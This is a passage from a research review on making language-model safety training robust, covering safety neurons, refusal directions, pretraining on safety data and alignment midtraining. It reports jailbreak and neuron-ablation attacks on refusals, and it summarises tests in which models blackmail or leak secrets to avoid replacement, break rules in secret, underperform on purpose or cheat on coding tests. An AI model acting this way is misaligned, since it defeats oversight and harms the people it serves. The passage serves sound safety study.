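Gao and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on sentiment, news topics, grammar and mathematics. After ordinary fine-tuning on sentiment, five jailbreaks succeeded 15% to 35% of the time against Llama 3.1, and switching off its main safety neurons succeeded 89% of the time. With NeuronGuard, the jailbreaks succeeded at most 1% of the time, and switching off the neurons succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 22% for SafeNeuron. NeuronGuard slightly lowered accuracy on the customer's task when that was sentiment, from 93% to 92%, but in Qwen2.5 it lowered accuracy on mathematics from 65% to 58%.

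The researchers also repeated the neuron test in five rounds, looking for new safety neurons each time, and the rate rose only to 9%. This is good evidence of backups beyond the first set. But the paper does not report over-refusal, and accuracy at sorting news stories would not show whether the model had started to refuse innocent questions.

It is also unclear whether practising without the main neurons is enough to help. Refusal training without any suppression left the neuron test at 71%. Adding suppression but leaving out the third term gave 78%, which is no better. Only the full method reached 4%. Perhaps the third term is essential because it trains the model to behave the same way with and without the neurons, whereas the second trains it only to refuse.

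### What the guarantee assumes

Gao and colleagues prove that their method lowers an upper bound on the attack success rate. Suppose a layer has *s* safety neurons, an attacker can exploit each with probability α, and the method suppresses a share ρ of them. The chance that the attacker exploits at least one changes as follows:

$$1-(1-\alpha)^{s}\;\longrightarrow\;1-(1-\alpha)^{(1-\rho)s}$$

With 100 neurons, α = 0.01 and ρ = 0.8, it falls from 63% to 18%. The proof needs five assumptions:

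- A simple classifier can nearly separate harmful from harmless requests, and the method finds at least some minimum share of the true safety neurons.
- The attacker disturbs only safety neurons, by a limited amount, and cannot use the suppressed ones.
- A small change in activations causes only a limited change in the output.
- The outputs with and without suppression stay close. In the example, their average divergence must be at most 0.10.
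- The attacker's chances with different neurons are independent.

The last assumption is doubtful because neurons in the same layer receive the same inputs. The second assumption, that the suppressed neurons are fixed at zero, is a bigger problem because it is true only during the training exercise. In the released model, those neurons work again.

The formula also assumes that exploiting any one safety neuron is enough for an attack to succeed, so adding neurons raises the risk. Without suppression, doubling them from 100 to 200 would raise the chance of a successful attack from 63% to 87%. If the neurons backed each other up, an attacker would have to defeat all of them, and adding more would lower the risk. The measured results therefore support NeuronGuard much better than the theorem does.

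### Many neurons can share one direction

Backups at one level of a network can depend on a single part at another level. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.3 to the activity along a refusal direction, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 1. The model can lose any six of these neurons and still refuse, because the other four add up to 1.2. But if something blocks the direction, all ten contributions disappear.

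Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Single Neuron of Failure*. Their training method keeps the 8,000 neurons most important to refusal switched off throughout, and randomly drops 15% of the activity in the others to prevent refusal from concentrating in another small group. They then removed either the trained models' main safety neurons or their refusal direction, and measured how often the models gave harmful answers to 313 requests.

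| Training | Qwen2.5 7B, neurons lost | Qwen2.5 7B, direction lost | Llama 3.2 3B, neurons lost | Llama 3.2 3B, direction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 89% | 96% | 56% | 42% |
| Ordinary safety training | 78% | 94% | 7% | 18% |
| SafeNeuron | 58% | 94% | 6% | 36% |
| Suppression and random dropping | 3% | 92% | 2% | 5% |

In Llama, the new method protected against both losing neurons and losing the direction. In Qwen, it protected almost completely against losing neurons but barely against losing the direction, seemingly because the many neurons that could produce a refusal were writing to that same direction. The paper concludes that the method generalizes to unfamiliar disturbances, but the Qwen result contradicts this for loss of the direction, the disturbance that matters most here.

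Protection the other way round looks more promising, because Coalson and Hong found that fail-closed training, which works on directions, also made refusal depend less on particular neurons. Three of their four original models lost most refusals in a neuron test that reduced general accuracy by less than 8%. After the training, models did not lose most refusals until accuracy had fallen by about 19%.

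Xie, Shi and colleagues also found that ordinary training on their refusal data provided much of the protection. On the neuron test, Qwen versions trained without the full combination of suppression and random dropping, including one with neither, scored between 7% and 12%, compared with 3% for the complete method and 89% for the released model. Gao and colleagues found far less benefit from refusal training alone. The two groups used different models, data and amounts of training, so it is uncertain how much of the protection comes from suppression.

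### Self-repair

Networks sometimes compensate for a lost part without any special training, which researchers call self-repair. They mostly study it in attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one token to another. In a common test, a model has to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some heads copy the right name, Mary, to the end of the sentence.

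*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a backup head for this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In the intact network, the head raised the score of the right name relative to the wrong one by 0.07. When the researchers removed the main heads, its contribution tripled to 0.21, while a randomly chosen head's contribution stayed near zero.

Some apparent repair involves no backup. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the right answer, and a second head, a counterweight, always subtracts a third of whatever the main head adds. The total is 2. Removing the main head also ends the subtraction, so the total falls to 0. An experimenter who saw a loss of 2 where the main head had contributed 3 might conclude that something had replaced the missing 1, when the counterweight had only stopped subtracting it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much self-repair is of this kind, with the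 counterweights already present in the intact model. On the name task, all seven heads that followed the paper's rule relating effect to the size of the disturbance were counterweights.

The distinction resembles the one between active and passive compensation by duplicate genes, and both kinds can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracked a small Pythia model as it lost ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. As the losses mounted, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less. By the tenth loss, these heads were suppressing almost nothing, so they could compensate little further. Blocking only the direct signal from the lost heads to the backups did not make the backups contribute more, which suggests that their response depends on wider changes in the network.

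These experiments concern word prediction, and a network could repair its predictions well without repairing its refusals. Coalson and Hong's first test did not block self-repair, but removing one direction still eliminated most of the models' refusals.

### Why backups need practice

Training does little to develop a backup while the main route works, because the push towards a correct token weakens as that token's probability rises. If suppressing the main route lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.05, the push becomes 95 times as strong and acts on the parts that still work.

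Duplicate genes last longer when they are in slight but constant use. The backup head in GPT-2 fits this pattern, because it was already contributing a little before researchers removed the main heads.

NeuronGuard's results suggest that the set of suppressed neurons has to be updated as the network changes during training. When Gao and colleagues updated the set every 50 steps, the neuron test gave 1%. The figure rose to 10% with updates every 400 steps, 26% with updates every 800 steps, and 29% with no updates. With a fixed set, refusal can presumably move to other neurons that are never suppressed in training. The random dropping in Xie, Shi and colleagues' method may prevent this in another way, since it worked well with a fixed set.

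Unused genes can decay through mutation, but disuse did not erase Llama 3's first refusal direction. Fail-closed training suppressed it during refusal practice in all ten rounds, yet harmful requests still activated it in the finished model. The danger to a spare route comes from later training that changes the weights it shares with other tasks, without any test of whether the route still works.

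This is a reason to repeat the exercise whenever someone fine-tunes the model, as NeuronGuard does. The added time is moderate if the set of neurons doesn't change too often. Fine-tuning took about 14 minutes with an update every 200 steps, and 44 minutes with one every 50. Another option is to protect the original route. Li and Kim report that freezing 7.5% of a model's components, chosen for their role in safety, preserved its safety during fine-tuning. Both methods require the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues did not test whether NeuronGuard's backups last when the model later goes through ordinary fine-tuning without it.

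### Two motives as insurance for each other

The same idea can apply to a model's motives. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks for both good character and a priority on safety, which mainly means not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI. Each is meant as insurance in case training fails to instil the other. If a model lacks good values but accepts oversight, people can notice and correct the problem. A model of good character should still treat people decently even if it doesn't prioritise safety.

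The two motives would count as degenerate in the biological sense, since they differ but can prevent some of the same harms. They provide less protection the more often they fail together, and shared failures seem likely because the same training process instils both in the same weights. A model that took on a malicious character, as may happen in emergent misalignment, could lose both at once. A model that had learned to seek reward might act as if it had both motives when it had neither.

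The constitution gives reasons for having two safeguards but does not measure how independent they are. The experiments on directions and neurons do not measure this either, because they measure refusal, which either motive could produce. To test independence, researchers could run an experiment similar to Coalson and Hong's, training copies of a model with one of the two motives deliberately weakened and checking whether the other still prevents harm in situations where the first normally would.

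## Putting safety data into pretraining, and when to start

Recovery training and the methods for building backup routes begin with a model that has finished pretraining. By then its representations, the patterns of activation that stand for words, topics and ideas, have largely formed, and safety training has to work with them. Several groups have instead put safety material into the pretraining text. They hypothesise that behaviour a model learns while its representations are forming is harder to dislodge than behaviour added at the end. The spring theory of Ji and colleagues also suggests this.

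### Preferences during pretraining

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate internet text, including insults, personal details and buggy code. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways to avoid this, and conditional training worked best. In this method, a reward model scores each passage by human preferences, and a marker records whether the score was good or bad. The model still learns from bad text, but it learns to associate that text with the bad marker. A user who wants good text starts the prompt with the good marker.

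Conditional training reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten, even when an attacker chose the prompt, and the model did about as well on other tasks. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), notes that two of the five methods each beat conditional training in one area. Penalizing bad text directly protected better against prompts designed to bring out toxic language, and deleting bad text gave better programming scores.

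### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a larger model, with 1.7 billion weights. The researchers scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. Another language model then rewrote text scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but adding context. For example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Text scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into articles for moral education.

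"Safety Pretraining" left some harmful text in the corpus but inserted a special marker for unsafe content at random positions in that text. The trained model can therefore estimate how likely the marker is to come next, and a decoding method called SafeBeam uses this estimate. SafeBeam extends several partial responses at once. At each step it discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker, then keeps the most probable of the remaining responses.

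All the models went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and afterwards nearly all harmful requests failed. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and tested them again.

| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe and rewritten text | 33.6% |
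| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The complete method, including tags | 8.4% |

The rate after mathematics was about 30% when the tags were introduced only during instruction tuning, and about 8% when they were in the pretraining text. This supports the hypothesis, although the model pretrained with tags had also seen far more tagged text.

Other groups have since tested the released model, SafeLM. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with SmolLM2, which has the same size and design but ordinary pretraining, after giving both the same instruction tuning. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised the average success rate of attacks on SafeLM from 0.16% to 0.80%, and on SmolLM2 from 2.58% to 14.16%. But SafeLM scored 26.6% on the MMLU exam, barely better than guessing, while SmolLM2 scored 49.6%.

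Maini and colleagues had found that SafeLM lost no general ability compared with a model given the same amount of pretraining. The results probably disagree because Shang and colleagues compared SafeLM, trained on about 600 billion tokens, with SmolLM2, trained on about 11 trillion. Their comparison of both robustness and ability therefore mixes the effect of safety data with that of much shorter pretraining.

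SafeLM also seems to refuse too much. Maini and colleagues found no such problem in their own test, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found that it refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice as many as that paper's own models. Different instruction tuning reduced this to 17.3%, but attacks then succeeded more often. Some of SafeLM's safety therefore comes from a general tendency to refuse.

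### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60%

Maini and colleagues used the safety material from the first token. A follow-up by many of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), varied the starting point. The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text, refusals and moral education at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, a model saw only safe text. They ran the experiment with and without tags.

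The researchers tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after one pass of training on GSM8K. A pretrained model does not yet answer requests, so they gave it the beginning of a harmful text and checked how it continued. They also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. The table lists the starting points with the lowest attack success rates.

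| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Timing mattered most after the mathematics training. The two extremes, starting at once and never starting, match models from the earlier paper, where the rates after mathematics were 8.4% for the complete method and 43.8% for safe text alone. Under ordinary decoding, models given safety data earlier complied with slightly more harmless requests and scored about the same or a little better on general tests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more harmless requests, but the answers they gave were more often helpful.

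The differences between neighbouring starting points are uncertain. Sam and colleagues sampled each model's responses five times to estimate random variation under ordinary decoding, but this does not show how much a second pretraining run would differ. Starting at 20% may therefore have beaten starting at 0% partly by luck.

An earlier start also means more safety data, since the data was in use for 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues reply that more of it did not consistently make models safer, so quantity alone cannot explain the results. But the safety data always continued to the end of pretraining once it started, so the study compares long exposure with short exposure. To find out whether early exposure has a lasting effect by itself, researchers would have to stop the safety data partway through and continue with ordinary text.

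### Why the best start depends on decoding

SafeBeam works only if the model predicts the unsafe marker accurately. A model that sees tags from the beginning has the most practice at this, which probably explains why an immediate start was best in three of the four tests. Practice does not explain the GCG result, where models that first saw tags later resisted better with SafeBeam.

Ordinary decoding does not use the marker's probability, so the model's own choice of words has to be safe. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language first, because safety material can then build on well-formed concepts. Safety material introduced too early may compete with basic learning and produce only shallow rules. They did not test this hypothesis.

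The models that saw only safe text were the least safe after pretraining. They had never seen a harmful passage with a warning or a harmful request with a refusal, so they had no examples of how to turn away from one. A model trained only on safe text can also work out harmful answers from harmless facts. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in an invented world of drugs and their effects, where a model may say what a drug does but must refuse to name a drug that causes a given harm. The researchers pretrained a small model on text that never went from a harm to a drug, then taught it to refuse such questions. With the start of the reply supplied, it still answered up to 30.6% of them correctly. After further harmless training, it answered 43.2%. The model had learned each drug's side effects and could work backwards from an effect to the drug. Removing every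 mention of harmful effects nearly stopped these answers, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73% to 54%.

Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish safe from unsafe text using a model's activations. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random unsafe passage above a random safe one. Probes on the last layer did best on models trained with tags from the beginning. Without tags, an early start helped only slightly.

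This fits the SafeBeam results, but it is weak evidence that early safety data makes refusal sturdier. The tags trained the models to mark unsafe text, and the probes then tested them on much the same distinction. Under ordinary decoding, the models that most clearly separated safe from unsafe text were not the safest, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues' distinction between recognizing harm and refusing.

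### Buffering or a stronger start

In both canalization and pretraining on safety data, something that happens early seems to protect the result from later disturbance. But a trait is canalized only if its response to disturbance is flat, as the mouse face's response to *Fgf8* mostly is. A model that is still safe after fine-tuning may have such a flat response, which would be buffering, or it may have started out safer, so that the same erosion leaves more safety behind.

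A simple calculation shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. If *A* is the attack success rate, a model's margin of safety can be defined as the log-odds of refusing:

$$m=\ln\frac{1-A}{A}$$

Suppose that an ordinary model starts with a margin of 4 and loses 2 with each dose of fine-tuning. A model with a stronger start begins at 6 and also loses 2 per dose. A buffered model begins at 4 but loses only 0.5. Their attack success rates would be:

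| Doses of fine-tuning | Ordinary | Stronger start | Buffered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 7.6% |

The second and third models look almost equally robust after one dose, but after three, one of them answers half of all harmful requests. A stronger start delays the damage by one dose in this example, while buffering slows it throughout. Sam et al. and Maini et al. gave their models only one dose, so either a stronger start or buffering could explain their results.

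In the test by Shang and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful replies by 0.64 percentage points for SafeLM and 11.58 for SmolLM2. Most of this difference disappears on the scale of margins, where SafeLM fell by 1.6 and SmolLM2 by 1.8. That is close to what a stronger start alone would produce, so the gap in rates is not strong evidence of buffering. The estimate for SafeLM is very rough, however, since its rates correspond to about two harmful replies before the fine-tuning and eight after.

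Models with equal margins at the start would make a better comparison. Shang and colleagues came close to this by using SafeLM as a teacher for copies of SmolLM2. One copy wrote its own responses, and the researchers trained it to match the probabilities that SafeLM gave to each next token. Like SafeLM, this student had an attack success rate of 0.16% before the mathematics training, and 5.16% after it. A second student, trained on responses SafeLM had written, went from 0.31% to 15.47%.

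The models started at nearly the same rate but eroded differently, which suggests that how a model acquires its safety behaviour affects how long that behaviour lasts. But models with rates near zero can still differ greatly in how strongly they favour refusal. The test always took the most likely next token, so a model that gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 60% could score the same as one that gives it 99.99%.

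### Evidence from matched starts

The clearest evidence of buffering concerns skills rather than safety. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 135 million weights on data that included none, some or all of a collection of texts about music. They then trained every model on the music texts until it stopped improving. All the models reached nearly the same loss, but after further training on chemistry, those that had seen more of the music texts during pretraining forgot less of them.

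Loss varies smoothly and does not hit a floor at zero as an attack success rate does, so the starting points were close. Feng and colleagues also ran a version in which every model saw the music texts exactly once, divided between pretraining and the later stage. Moving more of them into pretraining made the models worse at music at first but better after the chemistry training. Neither more data nor a stronger start can explain that later advantage.

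Reduced forgetting can have causes other than buffering. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by a team at the company DatologyAI, also mixed specialized texts into pretraining and found that models then lost less general knowledge when fine-tuned on the same texts. The team attributes this partly to the models already knowing more of the material and so needing less adjustment. A safety study could also find less forgetting if its early-start model happened to need smaller changes to learn the new task.

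For refusal itself, the best-matched comparison is less encouraging, because starting early gave no clear protection against later training. Minder and colleagues added short comments on the ethics of a passage, in the voice of the assistant, to about 10% of their pretraining documents. One 3-billion-weight model was trained on the comments throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only near the end. After identical post-training, both answered about 2% of plain harmful requests. Further training on chemistry texts raised the rate to 20–60% across all the models in the study. Mixing in 5% of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2% in every model.

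The early start did help on multiple-choice questions about values. The model with the early start scored higher both before and after the chemistry training, although both models got worse. Its higher initial score could explain its later lead, so the result does not show that its values eroded more slowly.

Li and colleagues came closest to a dose experiment on safety. They trained models to write a brief verdict, safe or unsafe, after every hundred words or so. One model was trained to do this in both pretraining and post-training, and another only in post-training. Both withstood fine-tuning on mathematics, but the second lost the behaviour faster as the amount of harmful fine-tuning increased. The first model's slower loss looks like buffering, but that model was also safer to begin with. Attacks that supplied the start of the reply succeeded 7.5% of the time against it and 17.7% against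 the other.

So canalization is a reasonable description of what happened to the musical skills, but for refusal it remains a guess. To test it, researchers could give a late-start model extra safety training until its margin equals that of an early-start model. They would have to measure the margin by the probability of a refusal, because the share of requests that get through is too coarse. They could then fine-tune both models on increasing amounts of the same data and measure the margin after each dose. Early training has provided buffering if the early-start model's margin falls more slowly, but not if both margins fall at the same rate. The early-start model would also have to finish pretraining on ordinary text, so that safety data was not the last thing it was trained on before post-training.

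### Small models and mild tests

One pass through a set of mathematics problems is a mild disturbance, and mathematics did the least damage of the harmless data that Qi and colleagues tried. Safety training during pretraining also protects much less when the new data are harmful. When Shang and colleagues replaced 20% of the mathematics problems with unsafe questions and answers, SafeLM answered 23.2% of harmful test questions. When they replaced 40%, it answered 40.8%. After Li and colleagues trained SafeLM for several passes on harmful examples, attacks on it succeeded more than 75% of the time, and still more than 60% of the time with SafeBeam.

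Li and colleagues' own method did better, with a rate of 7% after harmful fine-tuning, but only when the model's provider mixed about 30 of the original training examples into the new data and added a token that prompts the model to begin its verdict. Without these two measures, the rate was 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning and 20.75% even after fine-tuning on mathematics alone.

The models were also small, with at most 4 billion weights, and Sam and colleagues used about a tenth as much pretraining text as Olmo 3. Evidence about larger models is mixed. Minder and colleagues found that starting early gave an advantage on moral dilemmas that grew from about 4 percentage points in their smaller training runs to 19 in their larger ones. Resistance to jailbreaks was as good or slightly better with a late start, and that difference hardly changed. Li and colleagues found that models trained to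 judge safety only in post-training stayed behind at every size, but the gap narrowed quickly as models got larger.

The experiment also takes more computation to repeat with larger models. Each of Sam and colleagues' pretraining runs used 32 high-end processors for about a week, and testing a new starting point requires another run. After pretraining, commercial models go through long reinforcement learning, which none of these experiments included. Minder and colleagues consider it an open question whether values from pretraining would persist through it.

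## Teaching a model how AIs should behave before alignment training

The safety data in the pretraining experiments mostly taught models how to treat harmful text and harmful requests. Pretraining text also contains a lot about AIs, including science fiction, news reports and research papers about how an AI might deceive its makers. Developers tell an assistant that it is an AI, so this text may partly shape how it acts. A model's alignment prior is the set of expectations about AI behaviour it has learned before any training aimed at its own conduct. Several groups have tried to improve this prior by adding documents about how AIs behave or should behave, but they disagree about how far the effect reaches.

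### Good and bad AIs in the pretraining text

*Alignment Pretraining*, a study by the research group Geodesic, tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion weights. Each model went through 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining, and the models differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same text after a keyword filter had replaced the roughly 9% that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds. The third was trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and chooses well. The fourth was given the same proportion of documents in which the AI chooses badly. Both sets of documents imitated forms such as news stories, textbook chapters and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

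The researchers then asked 4,174 questions that each offered two actions, one of them harmful but tempting. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give the successor the developers' goals or secretly substitute its own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook that the researchers had kept out of the documents.

On the questions with matching documents, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 44.7% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text 30.9%. Documents about bad AIs raised the rate to 50.8%, and documents about good AIs lowered it to 9.2%. On the textbook questions, documents about good AIs also greatly lowered the rate, but documents about bad AIs made almost no difference (40.1%, compared with 39.6% for ordinary text).

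The researchers asked every question with the answer options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text favoured one position more than the others did, so part of its 44.7% score may reflect confusion rather than an expectation that AIs behave badly. This weakens the claim that ordinary web text makes models misaligned. The effect of the added documents is less in doubt, because some versions of them moved the rate to 0.9% or 73.5%.

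Those extreme rates came from models trained on the documents late. Some were trained on them only during midtraining, and others afterwards, in a further billion tokens that were half invented documents and half repeated midtraining text. All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training. Without any added documents, post-training lowered the rate of harmful choices from 44.7% to 34.9%. The table shows the rates for the other models before and after post-training.

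| When the model read the documents | Good AIs, before → after | Bad AIs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% → 13.2% | 50.8% → 26.9% |
| In midtraining only | 6.0% → 24.2% | 67.2% → 44.6% |
| After midtraining | 0.9% → 15.2% | 73.5% → 45.7% |

### A bad prior can persist too

Documents added after midtraining had effects in both directions that partly survived post-training. Documents about good AIs put the model 43.8 percentage points below the one with no added documents. After post-training it was still 19.7 points below, so 45% of the difference survived. For documents about bad AIs, the difference shrank from 28.8 points to 10.8, so 38% survived. When the documents were added during midtraining instead, 28% of the difference survived for documents about good AIs and 43% for those about bad AIs. On the log-odds scale, which treats changes near zero as larger, more of the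 effect survived for documents about bad AIs (37% to 44%) than for those about good AIs (20% to 24%).

Prompting for good behaviour did not remove a bad prior either. When the prompt described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about bad AIs after midtraining still chose the harmful action 42.6% of the time, compared with 33.5% for the model with no added documents.

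The symmetry does not hold for documents spread throughout training. The model trained on documents about bad AIs from the start was safer after post-training than the model trained without extra documents, with a rate of 26.9% against 34.9%. Its rate had begun to fall early in midtraining, although the share of documents about bad AIs had not changed. The researchers found this surprising and could not explain it. They trained only one model of each kind, so the result may be due to chance.

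The good documents also showed limited benefits in other comparisons. The finished 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 assistant, which was trained far more but without these documents, scored 15.2% on the same questions, about as well as the better Geodesic models. The documents reduced average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. They initially lowered the model's scores for traits such as Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a personality test, but post-training removed most of the personality differences between models.

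### Harmless and harmful fine-tuning afterwards

In the latest version of *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers fine-tuned the finished assistants on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python problems. The rates stayed close to where post-training had left them, regardless of what text about AI the models had been trained on. A preliminary draft had reported that models drifted back towards their pretrained rates after fine-tuning on about 120 million tokens of harmless data, which would have fitted the spring theory of Ji and colleagues, but that result did not hold up.

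Refusals, by contrast, can collapse after training on a hundred harmless examples. The two results concern different traits, since the model has to pick a letter in one test and turn down a request in the other. The fine-tuning was also mild in one respect, because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions during midtraining. Still, this study does not support the claim that harmless training brings a model's prior back.

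The researchers also fine-tuned the models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Such narrow training can produce emergent misalignment, and none of the pretraining conditions consistently protected against it. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model that had read about good AIs recommended absolute censorship. A good prior can therefore survive a long period of unrelated training and still be overridden by a small amount of harmful training.

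### The same documents in a reasoning model

The Geodesic models were too weak to work as agents, and their post-training left out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, addressed both limitations with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of Geodesic's documents about good AIs (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of documents about bad AIs, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

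On Geodesic's own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than those between Geodesic's models. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions. All three also chose well far more often than Geodesic's models did, which left less room for the documents to improve their choices.

The pattern mostly disappeared in ordinary conversation. OpenAI ran seven tests, on subjects including deception, power-seeking and compliance with the company's rules. The model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same on five of them. Documents about good AIs worked better in a test of whether the model blackmails someone who threatens to replace it, and documents about bad AIs worked better in a test of concern for human well-being.

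Both models did at least as well as the third on all seven tests. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI misbehaviour of any kind may make the subject more salient, so that the model learns good conduct more easily later. This could also explain why Geodesic's model that was trained on documents about bad AIs throughout ended up better than the one with no added documents, but not why the models given such documents late remained worse.

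The evidence that the documents helped was weakest in the agentic tests. Some checked whether the model would secretly break rules or underperform on purpose. Others used coding problems that nobody could solve honestly, so any pass was a sign of cheating. Each kind of document helped on some tests and not on others, and the average scores of the three models did not differ significantly.

### Documents that give reasons

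Two studies by Anthropic researchers and fellows, published in May 2026, reached much more hopeful conclusions about agents. Their documents mainly explain how a particular AI should behave and why, while Geodesic's describe what various AIs did.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) address the problem that examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one motive. They fine-tuned two copies of a Llama model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses tastes such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Before this, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these tastes to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art, clothes and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

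They then applied the method to agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. In their tests, a model that handles a company's email discovers that it may be replaced, and can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. They wrote a Model Spec, a document describing how a model should behave, which explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on about 41 million tokens of documents discussing this spec, and then trained them to imitate conversations that followed it.

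In Qwen3-32B, the documents and fine-tuning together cut the rate of harmful actions from 54% to 7%, compared with 14% after the same kind of fine-tuning without the documents. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 68% to 5%, compared with 48%. The documents alone reduced harmful actions much less than the combination did. In Qwen3, the documents also made less difference when there was more fine-tuning, and with up to 80,000 example conversations that included written reasoning, the model without the documents did nearly as well.

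Li and colleagues also compared a spec containing only rules with one that explained the values behind them. Some models trained on only the rules misused their own safety policies to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, explaining the values reduced how often this happened from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules reduced it only to 12%.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with blackmail by its own models. Safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted mostly of conversations without tools. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar agentic test, the model acted the way its pretraining text had taught it to expect AIs to act in dramatic stories. They support this with the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

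As a remedy, they trained the underlying model on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, along with stories in which AIs behave admirably. The stories did not mention blackmail. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, with narration showing how the AI handled criticism or set boundaries. After some further training on general conversations, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories.

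Geodesic had also tried fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, and found that it worked much worse than documents about specific dilemmas. The AI was often a minor character in those stories, and much of the text dealt with plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories were about the AI's decisions and the reasons for them, which may be why they did better, but no study has directly compared the two kinds of story.

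Including reasons also helped in fine-tuning on conversations. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the test, the rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, reduced the rate at least as much and also improved behaviour on broader tests.

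The researchers trained four versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning to test whether the benefit of the constitution documents would last. The versions trained on the documents kept their lead over the one that was not, and the researchers report that the two kinds of training reinforced each other. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

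### When later training disagrees

Later training will sometimes contradict the documents by accident. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) measured how much contradiction it takes to override them. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. In some documents, clerks follow a Charter that sets qualifications and shares out the work fairly. In others, clerks choose the cheapest option. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of one kind of document or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the Charter and minimizing cost lead to the same choice of crew.

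When the two motives later led to different choices, each model usually followed the motive it had read about. The Charter model chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive and repeated the fine-tuning. The Charter model then chose the Charter's crew 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

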